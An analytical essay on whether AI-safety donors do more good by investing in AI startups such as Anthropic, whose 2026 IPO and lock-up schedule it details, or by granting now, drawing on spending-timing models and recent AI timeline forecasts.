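Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026 and began trading on Nasdaq the next day. *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (Khaleej Times, 2026) describes the listing as the largest on record and puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion including stock options and restricted stock, or about $1.1 trillion without them.

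Anthropic's shares closed their first day at about $97, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They then fell nearly 16% in three sessions and were trading just below $83 on 26 November, according to Bourgi's *Elon Musk didn’t sell a single share in SpaceX’s record $85.7B IPO* (2026). A $100,000 Series A investment was therefore worth $37.9 million at the first close and about $32.4 million a week later.

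None of the safety-motivated investors could sell at $83 in the listing itself. Existing shareholders sold 23,648,646 shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that each of the seven founders planned to sell 3,378,378 shares, which adds up to exactly that total.

For everyone else, the lock-up ends in stages. Employees and directors could sell up to 10% of their locked shares from the first day. Investors who own less than 0.5% of the company can start selling on 15 December, and the founders must keep most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026).

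If the 0.5% limit refers to outstanding shares, an investor who put less than about $17 million into the Series A and bought no more shares is below it. Macroscopic Ventures may be below the limit, but Tallinn may not be, because he led the $124 million round and lead investors usually take a large part of a round.

Larger holders can expect most of their shares to become available for sale in 2027. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives the schedule from the prospectus Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Up to 1.7 billion shares become eligible for sale shortly after the company publishes its 2026 results. Up to 3 billion more become eligible after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus (mid-May), whichever comes first. Further releases come later in the year.

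Three billion shares would be worth $249 billion at $83 each, three times what the company and its founders sold in the listing. The price could fall sharply if many holders sell at once, so grantmakers shouldn't plan as if they already had $324 per dollar.

### Moskovitz and Macroscopic Ventures

Moskovitz's fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants. He has moved Anthropic shares worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle, so he can no longer profit from them. If he valued them at the March 2025 price, they were worth $7.4 billion at the listing and would have cost $23 million in the Series A. If he used the September 2025 price, they were worth $2.9 billion at the listing and would have cost $9 million in the Series A.

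Shares held by a nonprofit are not grants. Moskovitz also gives to causes such as global health and farm animal welfare, so safety work may receive only part of the proceeds.

Macroscopic Ventures invested in both Anthropic's Series A and its Series B, and made about $30 million in grants in 2025. Stock bought for about $550,000 in the Series A would have been worth enough at the September 2025 price to pay for those grants. But at the end of 2024 Anthropic did not allow shareholders to transfer stock directly, according to Notice.co, so the nonprofit may have funded the grants from other assets.

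### FTX

FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares in Anthropic's Series B in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then one of the largest donors in effective altruism. The exchange collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of defrauding its customers.

The managers of the bankrupt company sold the shares in two batches in 2024, for $884 million and $452 million, or $1.34 billion in total. That total is consistent with the share prices. The $500 million bought 44.5 million shares at $11.23 each, before the split, and new investors were paying Anthropic $30 a share in early 2024, which would make those shares worth $1.34 billion.

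FTX's Anthropic shares returned 2.7 times their purchase price in about two years, and the money went to FTX's creditors. The same shares would have been worth $37 billion at the listing. A donor who lost their shares in a bankruptcy, divorce or lawsuit would likewise have no proceeds to give, however well the investment had done.

### How much money has reached safety work

Tallinn received at most a few million dollars from the sale of DeepMind, and FTX's sale of its Anthropic stake produced no money for safety. Macroscopic Ventures' 2025 grants might have come from Anthropic shares.

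Tallinn gives much more than that. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, his main channel for grants, listed $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024, and he says about half of his giving doesn't appear there. But he has described his startup shares as hard to turn into cash and says cryptocurrency prices also affect how much he gives, so most of the money probably came from other assets.

These shares have probably funded tens of millions of dollars in grants so far at most, and perhaps much less. Anthropic's founders could give far more in the future, since KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that they have pledged 80% of their equity. But founders receive their shares for starting the company, and these founders did not have $124 million in 2021 to grant instead.

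### The Series A as grants

Anthropic's $124 million Series A was a huge sum for AI safety in 2021. The EA Funds programme that supported Kosoy and Shimi has granted just under $35 million since 2017, so the Series A could have paid for all its grants three and a half times over. At $60,000 to $100,000 a year per researcher, it would have paid for between 1,200 and 2,100 years of research. The field probably could not have found that many good researchers at once, so a sensible funder would have spread the money over several years.

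Up to now, granting the money would almost certainly have done more than investing it. The grants would have paid for four times as much safety work as Macroscopic Ventures' entire giving in 2025 did, and other researchers would have had up to five years to build on the results. The case for investing depends on what happens to the shares from 2027 onwards.

On paper, that case is very strong. Suppose the investors sell at $83 in May 2027, six years after the Series A, and 80% of the proceeds go to safety work. If a dollar does 20% less good with each year of delay, the later grants are worth about $68 for each dollar invested, or about $190 if the decline is 5%. A grant made in 2021 would do as much good only if the value of a later dollar fell by about 60% a year.

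That calculation assumes the last dollar does as much good as the first, which is a poor assumption for sums this large. If every Series A investor gave away 80% of their proceeds, there would be $32 billion to spend, about 30 times what Coefficient Giving planned for AI safety in 2026. Suppose instead that only $5 billion could be spent well, and that each of those dollars did a tenth as much good as a dollar in 2021. The later grants would then do as much good as $500 million in 2021, which is still four times the original $124 million but far less than 68 times.

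### Two winners among more than a hundred

DeepMind and Anthropic are famous because they succeeded, so their returns are a poor guide to what the next investment will return. By 2023 Tallinn had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, according to Semafor. Suppose he had invested $1 million in each of 100 companies. If Anthropic returned 324x and the others nothing, the portfolio would have returned 3.2x. If he had missed Anthropic and the rest had done as well as Norwegian startups outside the top 1%, it would have returned about 1.57x, roughly the same as an index fund over seven years.

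He probably put more than $1 million into Anthropic, in which case his real portfolio has surely returned more than 3.2x, but one company would still account for nearly all of the gain. The DeepMind sale was a strong return by venture standards, yet it brought in only a few per cent of what he has invested since.

A donor in 2021 would have had to estimate the chance of such a success. If the later grants are worth 68 times the investment, and the only other outcome is losing everything, a 1.5% chance is enough to match grants made in 2021. If they are worth only four times the investment, the required chance is 25%. Betting on a 1.5% chance would have been reasonable for a strong team of former OpenAI researchers, but few people would have been confident enough to put the chance at 25%.

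People familiar with the investment told CNBC that Tallinn did not expect Anthropic to become profitable, according to NDTV Profit. His success is therefore weak evidence that donors can predict which companies will do well. It may instead be evidence that donors should sometimes buy shares in companies they would be willing to support anyway.

Tallinn thinks venture capitalists might have valued Anthropic more highly in 2021, and that the founders chose investors like him because they did not want the profit motive to shape their early strategy. If so, the safety-minded investors got an unusual discount on a company that commercial investors also wanted, whereas the donors described in the previous section see only the startups that others have rejected. But this opportunity depended on personal relationships with a handful of founders.

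DeepMind and Anthropic became valuable by building powerful AI, so the return on these stakes doesn't show that safety work is profitable. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year in October 2026, driven largely by its coding tools. Investing in a company that tests other firms' models is a different bet. The CalypsoAI sale, which returned perhaps 7x to a seed investor, is a closer guide to what such a company might return.

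### Did the investments speed up AI?

Tallinn's plan to "displace money that doesn't care" depended on steering the companies he backed, but he did not take a seat on Anthropic's board. He argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who worked at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

When Tallinn judged the plan a failure in 2023, he told Semafor he was disappointed that Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded had not signed a Future of Life Institute open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still thought Anthropic took safety more seriously than its rivals, and believed it had held back its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. But he was not sure that Anthropic, or anyone,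 should be building such systems.

Shareholders have even less control now. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and that a separate trust elects most of the board. Even if the Series A investors all agreed, they could not outvote the founders on ordinary matters.

Critics go further and say the investments made things worse by helping create another company in the race. Tallinn had the same worry when he invested, telling Semafor that Anthropic was good for safety but also meant "proliferation". People who worried about AI have twice ended up adding a competitor. Google's purchase of DeepMind was one of the reasons Elon Musk and others started OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI to start their own company.

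Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic is now intense. According to The Paypers, OpenAI hurried to raise money from investors before Anthropic's listing and cut the price of its cheaper models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. thezvi also notes that Anthropic supports slowing down only if the whole industry does, but will let outside evaluators work inside the company either way.

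Tallinn replies that the founders would have raised the money anyway. He says that other companies started by former OpenAI staff had venture funding from the beginning. He also says that a world in which he had declined to invest does not look obviously better to him. One of his critics accepted that commercial investors would probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars. Tallinn accepted that having investors who cared about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

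Anthropic's funding history does not show whether venture capitalists would have paid for its first two years. Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research took part in the Series A, and FTX supplied $500 million of the roughly $580 million Series B. Large commercial investors arrived in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how popular AI products could be. Venture capitalists probably would have funded those first two years, given who the founders were, but perhaps with some delay or on terms that pushed the company to sell products sooner.

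If Tallinn is right, his investment changed little about Anthropic and mainly directed some of the company's profits to a donor who funds safety work. In that case, he can't take much credit for the company's safety research. If he is wrong, he shares the credit for that research and the blame for any acceleration of AI development.

The profits are large enough that they could make up for a fair amount of harm, but how much depends on how much good the later grants do. Suppose that $1 billion of grants in 2021 would have cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and that refusing to invest had a one-in-ten chance of keeping Anthropic from becoming a leading developer. If the later grants are worth 68 times the investment, the Series A did more good than grants in 2021 would have, unless Anthropic's existence raises the risk by more than about 8 percentage points. If they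 are worth only four times the investment, that limit falls to about 0.4 points. Someone who thinks a third leading laboratory makes a dangerous race noticeably more likely could easily put the added risk above 0.4 points. But Anthropic's existence would not count as a harm to someone who thinks it makes the other laboratories more careful.

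## How soon will the money be needed?

Anthropic's larger early investors can sell most of their shares in 2027, six years after they bought them. A donor who joins a seed round in December 2026 may wait longer, and transformative AI may arrive before they can sell. How much that matters depends on how likely it is and on what money can still do after transformative AI arrives.

### Patient philanthropy

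Some economists favour waiting much longer than seven years. In patient philanthropy, donors invest money for decades or even centuries, then give it away when it can do the most good. Philip Trammell of Oxford University makes the case for it in Wiblin, Lempel and Harris's *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (2020). At 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $17 million in 200 years. Later trustees will also know more about how to help, since a donor two centuries ago could not have known that bed nets prevent malaria. And it would be a coincidence if money could do the most good right now.

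Trammell also thinks most people care so little about the distant future that patient donors can buy influence over it cheaply. For example, a 100-year lease on land costs about 90% as much as buying it, so owning the land after the first century costs only the remaining 10%.

The argument for investing now and giving later requires investments to grow faster than the cost of doing good. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* points out that this argument relies on returns staying above economic growth. The money also has to survive wars, taxes and trustees who lose interest in the original cause.

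A formula shows when waiting wins. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, starts from a standard result about someone who spends a fixed fortune over time. In slightly simpler notation than his, the best share to spend each year is

(δ − η × r) ÷ (1 − η)

- r is the yearly investment return.
- δ is the yearly rate at which later spending loses value. In Trammell's example this is impatience, but a yearly chance that the money becomes useless has the same effect.
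- η measures how well large budgets work. At 0.3, doubling a year's spending does 23% more good.

If r is 7% and η is 0.3, spending anything now makes sense only if δ is above 2.1%. At a δ of 1%, the formula gives a negative number, so the donor always gains by waiting a little longer. The donor should spend about 11% of the fortune each year if δ is 10%, and about 40% if δ is 30%.

Transformative AI can raise δ well above that. A catastrophe might leave nobody to help, and a very good outcome might make everyone so rich that further gifts hardly matter. Trammell accepted both points in his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, but added that AI could favour saving, because it might raise investment returns, create better uses for money or make long-lived institutions more secure. On balance, he agreed that someone who expects transformative AI soon, by which he mainly meant within a decade,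 has a "very important and fleeting opportunity" to spend. He considered the answer unclear for later dates.

Trammell also distinguished between risks that donors can reduce and risks they can't. A 1% yearly chance of extinction that nobody could prevent would add only one percentage point to δ. Donors have a much stronger reason to hurry if their money can lower the risk, but nobody knows how quickly that opportunity is shrinking. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which defends waiting, acknowledges that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

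A small donor also has to consider what larger funders are doing. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) had already studied this problem. Trammell's later paper shows that when two funders support the same cause but differ in patience, the simplest outcome is for the impatient one to pay for everything early and the patient one to spend nothing until later. So a small donor should save everything if they think the whole field is spending too fast, and give everything now if they think it is spending too slowly.

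Tristan Cook, who has modelled spending on AI safety, thinks the field spends too slowly. He writes in *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* that he holds this view mainly because he expects advanced AI soon. If he thought it would probably not arrive this century, he would almost certainly want donors to spend less now.

### The Cook and Corlouer model

Cook built his model with Guillaume Corlouer. Their paper, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), examines how a funder should spend to maximize the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, goes well. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% of their capital on AI safety each year.

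The model has a single funder, who starts with $4 billion and decides each year how much to spend on research and on influence, and how much to leave invested. It tracks three amounts that build up or run down over time.

- **Money** grows by 20% a year at first, about as fast as the wealth of effective altruist donors had been growing, and the rate later falls to 8.5%.
- **Research** includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more new research, and about 3% of the stock goes out of date each year.
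- **Influence** is control over how companies develop AGI, through personal contacts or laws. Doubling a year's spending produces 15% more, and half of the stock disappears in 2.8 years. Competition also makes influence more expensive. A dollar bought 60% as much in 2022 as in 2015, and Cook and Corlouer expect that figure to fall to 2% eventually.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and more of one can partly make up for a lack of the other. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve. A little preparation barely helps, further work helps a lot in the middle, and the gains shrink again near the top.

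Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the model averages the chance of success over all possible dates, weighted by their probability. It also discounts later successes by 2% a year, because some other disaster might happen first. A program then searches for the spending plan with the highest average.

The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The easy, medium and hard cases for safety assume that the chance of success would have been 25%, 10% and 4%, respectively, if AGI had arrived in 2022.

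| Median date of AGI | Safety is easy | Safety is medium | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | About 25% | About 30% | About 35% |
| 2040 | About 18% | About 12% | About 8% |
| 2050 | About 15% | About 10% | 5–6.5% |

The recommended rate of spending is higher for earlier dates in every column. A harder safety problem raises that rate if the median date is 2030 but lowers it if the date is later. This is probably because a hard problem puts the funder on the flat lower part of the S-curve. Over 20 years, a funder can invest first and later spend enough to reach the steep part, but eight years is too short for that.

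The benefit of getting the schedule right also varies. Compared with spending 4% every year, the best plan raises the chance of success by 39% in relative terms if the median is 2030 and safety is medium. If the median is 2050 and safety is hard, it raises the chance by less than 2%.

### Money for the last months

Cook and Corlouer assume in their main results that AGI arrives without warning. They also consider a "fire alarm", a warning period when the funder learns exactly how far away AGI is. If the funder can spend 10% of the remaining money during a six-month warning, the chance of success is 36% higher than with no warning. If the funder can spend 20% over a year, it is 56% higher.

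A warning makes saved money more valuable because the funder can still use some of it just before AGI arrives. It is less clear whether the funder should therefore save more. Cook and Corlouer found that adding a warning to their main model raised the best spending rate, but an appendix suggests that the rate would be higher without one.

A seed investor would probably miss this opportunity altogether, unlike a donor with an index fund. Cook and Corlouer let the funder use only a tenth of the money, partly because some investments are hard to sell quickly.

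### How reliable the numbers are

Trammell commented on the model on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. He thought the model's approach was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, but that its mistakes made its numbers unreliable.

One mistake is that the relative value of spending before and after the warning depends on the unit of money. In the model, research output is spending raised to the power 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it. With money measured in millions of dollars, spending $100 million a year produces 3.2 times as much research before the warning as after it, leaving aside the model's other terms. With money measured in single dollars, it produces 100 times as much. Cook replied that this error did not affect the main results, which include no spending after a warning, but he had not yet worked through the other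 errors on Trammell's list.

Trammell also objected that most donors control only part of the budget and have to anticipate what the others will do. He accounted for this in his own work, which partly explains why he and Cook reach different conclusions. He conceded that treating AI safety as if it had one big funder might still be a reasonable approximation.

The model's inputs, of which there are about 40, are rough too. Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each estimate but sometimes no more. More than half of the wealth behind the $4 billion starting figure belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed the month after the model came out. The funder's schedule hardly matters if other people solve the safety problem, and Cook and Corlouer consider their treatment of other people's safety research the model's biggest weakness.

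An appendix added a month later draws most of the inputs at random from wide ranges, to look for a plan that works reasonably well in many situations. The best fixed spending rate was 4–6% of capital a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% after that. These results come from a small number of random draws, but a donor who is unsure about everything in the model should give them more weight than the 35% figure.

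*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the model to estimate how much a wrong forecast lowers the chance of success. It compares a forecast with a median date of 2027 to one with a median date of 2039. A funder who is nearly certain of the wrong forecast could improve the chance of success by roughly 20–40% in relative terms by switching to the right one. Changing the probability of either forecast by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference.

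### A simpler model

Michael Dickens finds much lower spending rates in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* In his model, all donors act together and decide once a decade how much of their money to spend on safety research. The world survives if researchers have done enough work by the time AGI arrives, but nobody knows when that will be or how much work is enough.

If the median date for AGI is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median date is a century away, donors should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even if it is a decade away, they should spend only 5% a year in the first decade, and 1–2% a year after that if AGI still hasn't arrived.

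Much of the difference between Dickens's results and Cook and Corlouer's comes from how they value leftover money. In Dickens's model, donors whose world survives can spend the rest of their fortune on other good things, so they give up something by spending everything beforehand. Cook and Corlouer give leftover money no value. When Dickens did the same in an earlier draft, the donors in his model spent a much larger share of their money each decade, sometimes all of it.

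Someone who cares only about preventing an AI catastrophe should therefore prefer the higher spending rates. Being happy to give to other causes afterwards is a reason to spend more slowly, although the money might do little good if the world is very rich by then.

Dickens's model is also too coarse for the shortest forecasts. It treats a whole decade as one step, so a donor can't use it to choose between spending in 2027 and spending in 2034. It also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, which makes late spending look better than it is.

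### What forecasters expect now

Both models are several years old, and some forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, after adding forecasting methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

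The change in November was larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would prefer having only AI researchers to having the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, whose previous forecast was the earliest in the group, had given only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

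The new forecast responds to an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the speed-up. But METR would not be surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published the forecast quickly and may have made modelling errors.

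In July 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a later median date for the first general AI system, October 2032. When Cook and Corlouer built their model in 2022, the site's median for AGI was 2040.

Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the typical expert puts the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. If AGI arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The survey uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires the AI to outperform a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical job.

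Each of these milestones differs somewhat from transformative AI. A superhuman AI researcher could exist for some time before it changes the rest of the world, and a system could transform the economy while still being worse than people at a few jobs.

The new dates also change which row of Cook and Corlouer's table applies. Their 2030 median was about eight years away when they wrote, so the Metaculus date, about six years away, best fits the row where the funder should spend 25–35% a year. The November forecast is earlier than anything in the table. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures are closest to the bottom row, where the funder should spend 5–15% a year.

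### Will a seed investment pay out in time?

If a seed investment made in December 2026 takes seven to ten years to pay out, the money will arrive between December 2033 and December 2036. That is years after the AI Futures Project's forecast, one to four years after the Metaculus median, and more than a decade before the experts' median.

A median alone doesn't give the chance that the money arrives in time, because AI could come much earlier or later. The next table uses a log-normal distribution, as both models do, so the arrival date can fall much further after the median than before it. The experts' answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2050 and 80% before 2100, which sets the shape of the long forecast. The other two forecasts have the same spread, so there is a 75% chance that AI arrives within about twice the median wait. The short forecast assumes that transformative AI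 follows about a year after a superhuman AI researcher, with a median of December 2028.

| Forecast | Median date | Payout comes first after 4 years | After 7 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, from the AI Futures Project | December 2028 | 25% | 11% | 6% |
| Middle, from Metaculus | October 2032 | 64% | 43% | 30% |
| Long, from the Forecasting Research Institute | About 2057 | 98% | 93% | 87% |

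Suppose safety grants keep their full value until transformative AI arrives and are worthless afterward. If the startup returns 2.5x after seven years and 80% of the proceeds go to safety work, each dollar invested is worth $0.22 of grants made today under the short forecast, $0.86 under the middle one and $1.86 under the long one. For investing to match granting now, the startup would have to return about 11x, 2.9x or 1.3x under those respective forecasts.

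Under the short forecast, the value of a later dollar effectively falls 27% a year, compared with 11% under the middle forecast and 1% under the long one. Startups have returned 2x to 2.6x on average before fund fees. On these assumptions, granting the money now is clearly better than investing in an average startup under the short forecast, better by a smaller margin under the middle one, and worse under the long one.

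The result for the short timeline depends heavily on how likely a long delay is. If the 75% date were three times as far away as the median instead of twice, the chance that a payout after seven years comes in time would double to 22%, but the startup would still need to return almost 6x.

The choice also depends on how much good money can do after transformative AI arrives. Under the short forecast, the 2.5x startup would match a grant today if a dollar granted after that point did 44% as much good as one granted now. Someone might believe that if they expect a long period in which donors can still improve how the world handles AI, but would not if they expect either catastrophe or abundance.

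A grant made today can also come too late. Under the short forecast, a three-year research project has a 34% chance of finishing before transformative AI if it starts now, and a 6% chance if it starts in seven years. The later grant is therefore worth 16% as much as the earlier one, instead of 11%. The short forecast favours grants that help within months, so it is a weaker argument for granting now if the donor's best option is to train new researchers.

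A donor who finds more than one forecast plausible should work out the chance of being paid before transformative AI under each, then average those chances. If the short and long forecasts are equally likely, the average chance for a payment after seven years is 52%, so the investment is worth $1.04 per dollar. Averaging the two median dates instead gives 2043, which would overstate the chance as 80% and the value as $1.60.

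Tallinn has conceded that investing in startups and giving away the proceeds works poorly if transformative AI comes very soon, because the shares are hard to sell. Anthropic is about as successful as a startup can be, yet its larger early investors still have to wait until 2027 to sell, the year Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake human researchers.

It also weakens his argument that he should invest because the world needs his giving more when AI advances quickly. Fast progress may raise the value of AI shares but leaves less time to sell them, so they may be worth the most on paper when he can't use the money. Early exits would help, but under the short forecast even a four-year wait has only a 25% chance of ending in time.

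### Should donors plan for the earliest dates?

A donor might accept the short forecast and still plan for a later date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that people should consider both how likely each scenario is and how much good they could do in it. It compares scenarios in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In each world, the good a donor does by preventing an AI takeover depends on how much they reduce the risk and on how good the future would be without a takeover. In Forethought's two sets of estimates, that future is 29% or 54% more valuable in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It is 58% or 93% more valuable in the 2035 world than in the 2045 world, when authoritarian governments are likely to have more control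 over AI.

So someone who could reduce the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would have to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers can probably manage that, because they can start immediately and fewer people are working on the problem. It advises funders to focus closer to 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well with little time to start organisations or train people. Slower progress might also let funders hire many AI workers that are as capable as people but still under human control.

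The 2035 scenario suits a seed investor fairly well. Money that arrives in December 2033 would leave two years for grants, but it would be a year late if it arrived in December 2036. For work on improving the future if there is no takeover, such as preventing coups that use AI, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for even later dates, around 2045.

The argument is weaker for someone with $100,000, because it is difficult to find good uses for billions at short notice, but a donor with that much can still pay a researcher's salary this year. Forethought also leaves the probability of each world out of its comparison. If a donor thinks the 2027 world has a 60% chance and the 2035 world 20%, money must do three times as much good in the 2035 world to justify planning for it. The future is 1.3 to 1.5 times as valuable in the 2035 world, so the donor would also have to reduce the risk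 by at least twice as much there.

Forethought calls the note rough and says a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made the future of the 2027 world look most valuable. The note also appeared in January 2026, ten months before Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027.

Even a donor who plans for the earliest dates might have reason to own shares for a while. Forethought expects investments in the current leading AI companies to be most useful if AI arrives early, because a later date leaves more time for a crash or for rivals to overtake them. Since Anthropic listed in November, a donor can own its shares without the long wait that a seed investment involves.

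## Does a dollar buy more safety work now or in several years?

Even if a startup pays out before transformative AI arrives, other donors may by then be giving many times as much as they do today, and the best projects may already have all the money they can use. But the field may also have more researchers to support, better evidence about what works, and AI systems that donors can pay to do research. Together these changes determine v, the value of a later dollar relative to a dollar now, if the money arrives in time.

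### How fast safety funding is growing

An estimate posted online in 2026 puts this year's donations to AI safety non-profits at about $1.6 billion, including about $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving. The estimate uses a fairly strict definition of safety work. It puts recent growth in donations at 1.6-fold a year, compared with an average of roughly 1.8-fold a year since 2017, when donors gave about $9 million.

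80,000 Hours guesses that donors had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026, so this year's giving equals about a third of that.

Safety giving can't keep growing at its current rate for long. Another seven years of 1.6-fold annual growth would bring it to $43 billion a year, more than some forecasts of total giving from AI fortunes to all causes. But even much slower growth could change what a later dollar can do.

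### What AI fortunes could add

In the best-known forecast, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that giving away a tenth of this each year would come to about $40 billion, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

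The 10% annual payout is an assumption. If donors paid out 2% instead, the same assets would produce $7.4 billion. The historian Benjamin Soskis told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects donors with AI money to feel more urgency than earlier generations did.

Anthropic is putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which it will own outright, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, puts the stake at about 847 million shares, worth $70 billion at the listing price of $83. The board can add another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by half.

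Staff can also pledge shares to charities they choose. Anthropic then gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer ones, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about half of the staff take part. UA.News cites TechCrunch's estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion and that the company could add $53 billion. TechCrunch seems to have used a share price of around $95, so at $83 the two sums would be about $20 billion and $46 billion.

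Anthropic and its people have set aside or pledged about $249 billion at the listing price. The largest item is the founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity, at $112 billion. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the share price limits how much they can give.

The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion without saying how quickly it will spend the money. According to The Counterfactual, a blog on AI policy and funding, the foundation holds $180 billion in OpenAI equity, so the commitment equals about a seventh of that stake.

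| Source | Value, with Anthropic shares at $83 | When it could reach charities | Who decides where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Mostly after November 2027 | Each founder |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has given no date | Anthropic |
| Company match | $46 billion | As staff make their gifts | Presumably the staff |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | The staff |
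| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion committed | The foundation has given no period | The foundation's board |

Staff can sell another 35% after Anthropic's first quarterly results, on top of the 10% they could sell on the first day, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. The schedule in Financial Express shows more shares becoming available for sale after the results for the second quarter of 2027. Nearly all of this stock could therefore become available while a startup raising its seed round today is still private.

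Some of it will reach charities much later than that. Staff can put their gifts into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for paying the money out.

### How much of it will go to safety

Most of these donors have other causes too. The Public Benefit Fund may make large gifts to traditional non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly, and Anthropic has named AI's effect on jobs as one focus. Taylor (2025) announced a $50 million round of grants in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* for AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity, none of which is safety research. Coefficient Giving, which many expect to direct a lot of Anthropic money, in July raised its commitment to GiveWell, a global health charity evaluator, to $1 billion.

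But if even 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion a year went to safety work, the field would receive another $1.9 billion annually, more than doubling this year's total.

The person who made the $1.6 billion estimate has also guessed how much of Anthropic's value will end up paying for good safety work, starting from who owned the company after its May 2026 funding round.

- Founders owned about 10% and will spend 17% of that on good safety work.
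- Staff owned about 24% and will donate 14% of that well.
- Investors owned about 66%. Safety-minded philanthropists hold 5% of the investors' shares and will donate 70% of those well.

These add up to a little over 7% of the company, or about $105 billion at the listing valuation. The author calls the inputs quick guesses that nobody should defer to. Another 2026 analysis also gives roughly $100 billion for AI safety philanthropy as a whole, but cites another person's estimate of about $40 billion. Spending a tenth of any of these sums each year would add $4 billion to $10.5 billion to current annual giving.

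The money may also be spread unevenly within safety. One critic expects Anthropic's shareholders to fund mostly the kind of inoffensive technical research AI companies already do, and to give very little to campaigns to slow AI down. Anthropic says its fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving. Donors who give later could therefore face far more competition to fund technical research than political work.

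### The case for granting now

Funding takes years to produce experienced people. A new researcher needs training, a mentor and time to learn which problems matter, and a new policy organisation needs a track record before officials trust it. A donor who funds either in 2033 can expect results around 2036.

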